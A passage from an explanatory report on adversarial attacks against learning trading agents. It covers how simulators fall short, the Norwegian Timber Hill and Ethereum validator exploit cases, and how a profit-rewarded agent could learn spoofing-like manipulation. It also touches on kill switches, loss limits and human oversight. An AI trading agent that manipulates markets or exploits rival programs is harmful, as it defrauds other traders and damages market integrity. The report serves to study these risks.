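No published trading study seems to have carried out the whole test. Spooner and Savani came closest when they froze their market maker and trained a best response to it, but their adversary set market conditions and could not trade. Wang and colleagues (2023) trained their market makers against a single stored adversary. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their hardened market maker in a market controlled by the kind of adversary it had already faced in training. *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents* (2024) applies PSRO to a simulated economy, but measures how much agents could gain by switching to strategies that the training had already found, so an undiscovered exploit would not affect the result.

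Adversarial training would have made an agent safer, even without bringing it to equilibrium, if new adversaries took much less from it than from an agent trained in random markets, or needed many times more computing to do the same damage. If they took as much with no more computing, the training would have protected the agent only against the kinds of attack it had already met.

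## Whether an attack would work and pay in a real market

An attack that succeeds in a simulator may fail or lose money in a real market, where the attacker has to find the victim among many other traders, cover the cost of failed attempts, and profit before the victim's owner intervenes. People overcame these obstacles in two cases that reached the courts, one in Norway and one in the United States. Neither is known to have involved reinforcement learning, but both show what can make a trading program vulnerable.

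### What simulated markets leave out

A simulator has to reproduce both the rules of the exchange and the behaviour of the other traders. ABIDES, the simulator Ataiefard and Hemmati used, reproduces the rules well. It keeps a limit order book, fills orders much as a real exchange does, and delays the messages between traders and the exchange. The other traders are harder to imitate. In Ataiefard and Hemmati's markets, none of them looked for signs of manipulation or tried to profit from the adversary's habits.

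Researchers can instead replay real traders' recorded orders, as Gao and colleagues did. But if the agent buys every share on offer at $1.53, the recorded traders carry on as if those shares were still for sale.

Whether an attack is profitable often depends on how other traders react. In the earlier bubble example, the speculators gained only if feedback trading was strong enough to outweigh the arbitrageurs. The mix of traders a researcher chooses for a simulator therefore largely determines whether an attack makes money there.

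A simulator can match records of ordinary trading closely and still be wrong about how traders would respond to an attack, because those records contain few known attacks. This limit applies to Jafree and colleagues' simulated order book, which reproduces the way real price impact grows and fades.

A simulation can overstate or understate how well an attack would work in a real market. The adversary may learn to exploit a pricing formula that no real market follows, or a real trading program may have faults that its simulated counterpart lacks.

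### Two day traders and a broker's program

A fault of this kind cost the broker Timber Hill money in 2007 and 2008. The Norwegian supreme court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012) describes two day traders who independently found a weakness in the program that Timber Hill used as a market maker on the Oslo stock exchange. The program changed its prices after each trade, however few shares changed hands, so the traders could move its prices cheaply and profit. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names the traders, called A and B in the judgment, as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. Both traded by hand against a program that followed fixed rules.

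| | Trader A | Trader B |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the charges | 9 January to 14 March 2008 | 21 November 2007 to 31 March 2008 |
| Occasions | 30 | 42 |
| Total gain before fees, in kroner | 156,442 | 243,000 |
| Average gain per occasion, in kroner | 5,215 | 5,786 |
| Suspended sentence, 2010 | 90 days | 120 days |
| Confiscated gains, 2010, in kroner | 105,000 | 165,000 |

An appeal court overturned the convictions in 2011. The supreme court upheld the acquittals on 2 May 2012, by three votes to two.

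### Finding the victim

Where trading is anonymous, an attacker sees orders but not who placed them. The Norwegian traders first noticed that prices for some rarely traded shares moved automatically after each trade, and concluded that a computer was responsible. When one of their own trades went through, they received confirmation that Timber Hill was on the other side.

Other traders could not identify the attackers so easily. They could see that the trades came through the same broker, but not that one person was behind them all. The court thought it would take a trained eye to recognise that the price changes did not reflect real interest in the shares.

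It also mattered that few other people traded these shares. The court noted that other buyers and sellers could have disturbed the price changes the traders wanted. They would also have made the program harder to recognise. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% suspicion that a certain quote belongs to its target, which changes its quote after 90% of small trades. In a busy market, other traders happen to make the same change 30% of the time. Each observed change then triples the odds, and three changes raise the probability to 21%. In a quiet market, where the coincidence occurs 5% of the time, three changes raise it to 98%.

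An attacker may not need to target a particular victim if many agents have the same weakness. The sequence of orders that Goldblum and colleagues calculated to fool one forecasting program also worked on another. *Monsters in the deep* (Hall, 2024) gives a reason to expect more shared weaknesses. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, expects firms to converge on whichever design of trading network works best, because investors would then have little financial reason to back alternatives. He describes this as an intuition and accepts that neural networks might instead create a market as varied as today's.

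The need for private information is a more serious obstacle for the kind of adversary that researchers train. Ataiefard and Hemmati rewarded theirs using the victim's action probabilities, which a real exchange does not publish. The Norwegian traders did not need such data because they could judge their method by their own profits. A profit-seeking exploiter could do the same, so it is a more plausible threat in a real market than an agent rewarded for a particular victim's losses.

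### Whether the attack pays

The Norwegian traders made a profit overall, despite losing money on some occasions and paying brokerage fees on every trade. Ataiefard and Hemmati's adversary lost between 17% and 40% of its budget on average. One reason for the difference is that the Norwegians cared only about profit, while the adversary was also rewarded for how much it disturbed the victim. Another is that Timber Hill's program reacted to small trades as readily as to large ones. Normally, a trader who wants to move the price further has to trade more and pays for the price impact when reversing the trades.

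Learning by trial and error adds another cost. The Norwegians could work out a simple rule by watching it, but Ataiefard and Hemmati's adversary had to learn by acting, and it could make up to 4.7 million decisions in its four days of training data. If only one decision in ten had led to a trade, and each trade had lost one krone, the training would have cost 470,000 kroner in a real market, more than the 399,442 kroner the two Norwegians made together.

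An attacker could avoid most of this cost by training in a simulator first, but would then need good copies of the victim and the traders around it. A copy built from the victim's orders would be least reliable in situations the victim rarely meets. Those are the kind of situations in which Gleave and colleagues' adversaries found weaknesses in simulated robots.

The quiet market helped the Norwegians but also limited their gains. There were few shares to trade, and the Norwegians typically had to finish within minutes, before another trader broke the pattern. In a busier share, there would have been more money to make, but they would also have faced more competitors, some of whom might have traded against them.

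### How long the victim stays vulnerable

The traders' method worked for about four months. Their trading set off alarms at the exchange several times between December 2007 and March 2008. In February, the exchange assigned an investigator, and on 14 March it halted trading in one of the shares because activity and volatility had grown so much. Timber Hill eventually stopped its program from changing prices in this way.

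That delay accounted for most of the profit. On average, each trader made about 200,000 kroner from 36 occasions. If Timber Hill had corrected the program after three, each would have made about 17,000. A method that cost 50,000 kroner to develop would have paid well over 36 occasions but lost money over three.

A program's owner may also choose not to fix a known weakness. The court's majority remarked that an imperfect program can be a sound business choice if fixing it would cost more than the losses. An attacker who takes little each time might therefore be able to exploit the weakness for longer.

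One of the dissenting judges observed that a human trader would soon realise that such pricing loses money, whereas the program repeated its mistake until the people responsible for it noticed. A learning agent whose policy no longer changes would also keep repeating its mistakes. Continued training would let it adapt, but Hall warns that neural networks can react too strongly to new information and overwrite what they learned earlier. In a similar case, Gleave and colleagues retrained a simulated runner against an adversary, and it then did worse against an ordinary opponent.

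Hall therefore recommends human oversight, loss limits and a *kill switch* that stops the agent. If an agent loses $10,000 whenever it meets a certain pattern of orders, a limit could stop it after it has lost $1,000. But a rival that wants the agent out of the market for the day would then have to cause only $1,000 of losses.

Deciding when to use the switch can also be hard. Hall asks whether a tiny change in market prices, accidental or malicious, could turn an agent's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". A person watching the agent could not easily tell whether it had made an error or found real information. An owner who stops it after every surprising decision would also stop some of its best trades.

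### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

Sometimes a person has no time to intervene. In April 2023, brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from other people's trading programs in 12 seconds, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. The programs traded on Ethereum, a network that records cryptocurrency transactions in a public ledger. Computers called validators check new transactions before the network adds them to the ledger in batches called blocks.

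The victims ran trading programs that tried to exploit other traders. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026) explains that such programs look for a large order waiting to go through, buy ahead of it, and sell after it has pushed up the price. Prosecutors said the brothers planted trades as bait and then used a flaw in software that most validators run. The network penalised the brothers' validator by about one ether, the network's currency, a tiny amount compared with what they made.

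The programs followed a predictable pattern, as Timber Hill's did. But the brothers also ran a validator, and the flaw let them affect which trades went through, which an adversary that can only place orders could not have done. Even a trading agent hardened against hostile orders would still have been exposed to a fault in the market's own software. The losses occurred faster than a person could have responded, so only a limit set in advance could have reduced them.

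News reports on the case mention no learning system on either side. Prosecutors indicted the brothers in May 2024, and Protos' *Code is Law* lists charges of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud, launder money and receive stolen property. Raymond's *Mistrial declared for MIT-educated brothers accused of $25 million cryptocurrency heist* reported that the jury could not reach a verdict in November 2025. A prosecutor had told jurors that the brothers baited the programs with a trade that was not what it seemed. The defence called their strategy legitimate in a very competitive market. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026, and UA.News reports that her decision closes the case.

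### Why the courts acquitted

In the Norwegian case, all five judges agreed that the traders' conduct matched the wording of the ban on market manipulation. Their trades gave misleading signals about demand for the shares and created artificial prices. The ban's wording covered the trades even though they were real and sometimes lost money, and even though the artificial prices lasted only minutes. The judges cited a 2011 ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice that an artificial price need not last for any particular time. In that case, a trader had held a price at €73 for one second, bought 4,350 shares at it, and soon afterwards could sell at about €80.

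Three of the Norwegian judges nevertheless voted to acquit, though they expressed doubt. They held that the ban has an unwritten exception for conduct lawmakers did not mean to punish. The traders had acted openly, given no false information, and traded on too small a scale to do the market much harm. Expert witnesses said other market participants generally accepted such conduct. Their trading had also led Timber Hill to correct its program, which made the market more efficient. The majority was uneasy about making it a crime for investors to adapt to a program's predictable behaviour.

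The two dissenting judges replied that the traders' only purpose was to profit from prices they had distorted. The traders could have reported the fault to the financial regulator, but exploited it until the exchange caught them. The dissenters also saw signs of wider effects, since a manager at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times and movements in one of the shares had affected the bank's own products.

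Judge Clarke's reasoning in the American case was narrower. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, and she found that the prosecution had not proved one. UA.News reports her view that placing a transaction in Ethereum's public queue is not a promise to complete it. The brothers' validator had also sent false data, but the receiving software never checked that data, so it did not affect what the software did.

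Protos reports that Clarke called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment" with no terms of use and compared the case with that of Avraham Eisenberg, who exploited the cryptocurrency exchange Mango Markets in 2022. A court overturned the charges against Eisenberg in 2025 for similar reasons. Clarke also noted that the brothers had not traded on a regulated market with rules against such conduct, and said she was not deciding whether they had broken other laws. Her ruling therefore offers little protection to someone who attacks a trading program on a stock exchange.

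### Intent when an agent learned the conduct

European rules focus on what trades do to the market. Norway's ban implemented a 2003 EU directive. The Norwegian court explained that lawmakers expected intent to be hard to prove, so their definition of manipulation doesn't require it. The Market Abuse Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2016, keeps this approach and explicitly covers algorithmic trading. EU countries must treat manipulation as a crime when it is intentional and serious, but their regulators can act without proof of intent.

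In the United States, the main legal definitions of market manipulation include intent. The Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures, defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order is filled. The Securities Exchange Act forbids trading that moves a share's price if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Some rules go further, including one that the US commodities regulator adopted in 2011, which also covers reckless deception.

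Suppose an agent rewarded only for profit learns to place large offers and cancel most of them, because prices often moved in its favour before it cancelled. A European regulator could ask whether the offers misled other traders. An American prosecutor would also have to show that someone intended to cancel them. The high cancellation rate would not settle the question of intent, because honest market makers also cancel many orders as prices change. Nor would the agent's reward, which depends only on profit.

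The prosecutor would have to look at the people behind the agent. Developers who saw the pattern in tests and deployed the agent anyway would be easier to prosecute than developers who had no reason to expect it. Hall takes a stricter view, though he is giving a regulator's opinion about how firms should behave, not stating criminal law. He argues that managers who choose a complex model over a simpler one are responsible for any difference in its behaviour, and cannot use misunderstanding it as an excuse.

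Someone who trained an adversary to harm a rival would have written that aim into its reward, which would be evidence of intent to harm but not necessarily to mislead. A legal test based only on the reward would misjudge both Wang and colleagues' hostile market maker, which offered better prices and misled nobody, and Dou's speculators, which learned to create bubbles with only an ordinary profit motive.

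The Norwegian majority's reasons for leniency would apply only partly to a learning agent. The agent might trade openly and without any human intending to manipulate the market, which would count in its owner's favour. But the two day traders escaped punishment partly because they were too small to do much damage, whereas an agent could repeat the conduct all day, in many shares, for a large firm.

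### How many learning agents there are to attack

An attack on learning agents also needs learning agents in the market. Hall described his May 2024 speech as an extended thought experiment about *deep trading agents*, his name for neural networks that choose and carry out trades. He understood that firms were using deep learning to find trading signals, then acting on them with simpler, more predictable programs. He also warned that deep trading agents could learn to profit by making a shock worse, and Reuters (2024) reported his view that firms must avoid such strategies.

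In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports a similar conclusion. The committee found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI, including complex deep learning, in their core trading and investment activities. Firms had judged that the risk of using systems they could not interpret or predict outweighed the likely gains.

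The committee expected the risks to grow, possibly fast, as the technology improved and more firms adopted it. It also said that a firm deciding whether to use trading agents may ignore the harm to others, such as sharper price movements. It asked the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to study the use of AI agents in payments and financial markets.

Some of that work now relies on simulation. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is testing how AI agents might affect trading, including whether they would trade as a herd. The Bank faces the same difficulty as academic researchers, because its results will depend on how the simulated traders respond to each other.

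Professional traders also doubt that such agents will arrive soon. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (November 2026) reported that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while, because agents might go rogue and because clients value human relationships.

Amateurs have moved faster, mostly with agents built on large language models. The Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes a software engineer, Jake Nesler, who gave his agent about $30 to trade on Kalshi, a *prediction market* where people bet on future events. The agent won about 60% of its trades on the price of Bitcoin but eventually lost everything. Polymarket, another prediction market, and several cryptocurrency exchanges have made it easier for AI agents to trade. The effect on these markets is still unclear.

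CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* reports estimates that bots hold 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable accounts and that AI agents operate more than 30% of its wallets. These figures are second-hand and do not show how many of the programs learn from their own trading. Its writer, a river scientist who had never traded before, used an AI coding tool to build an agent for prediction markets. He argues that the Financial Policy Committee is watching the wrong people, because it monitors regulated firms while thousands of individuals build agents that nobody counts.

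His argument about financial stability also applies to attacks. Many of these agents rely on the same few language models, so they may share habits that an attacker could exploit without identifying any one victim. Nesler's agent kept returning to large, well-known companies until he overrode it, a preference that probably came from the financial advice in its model's training data. Amateur owners may also lack the loss limits and supervision of a professional firm. Trading in prediction markets is often thin, as it was in the shares where Timber Hill's program lost money, so an attacker would face little interference but could also win little from each contract.
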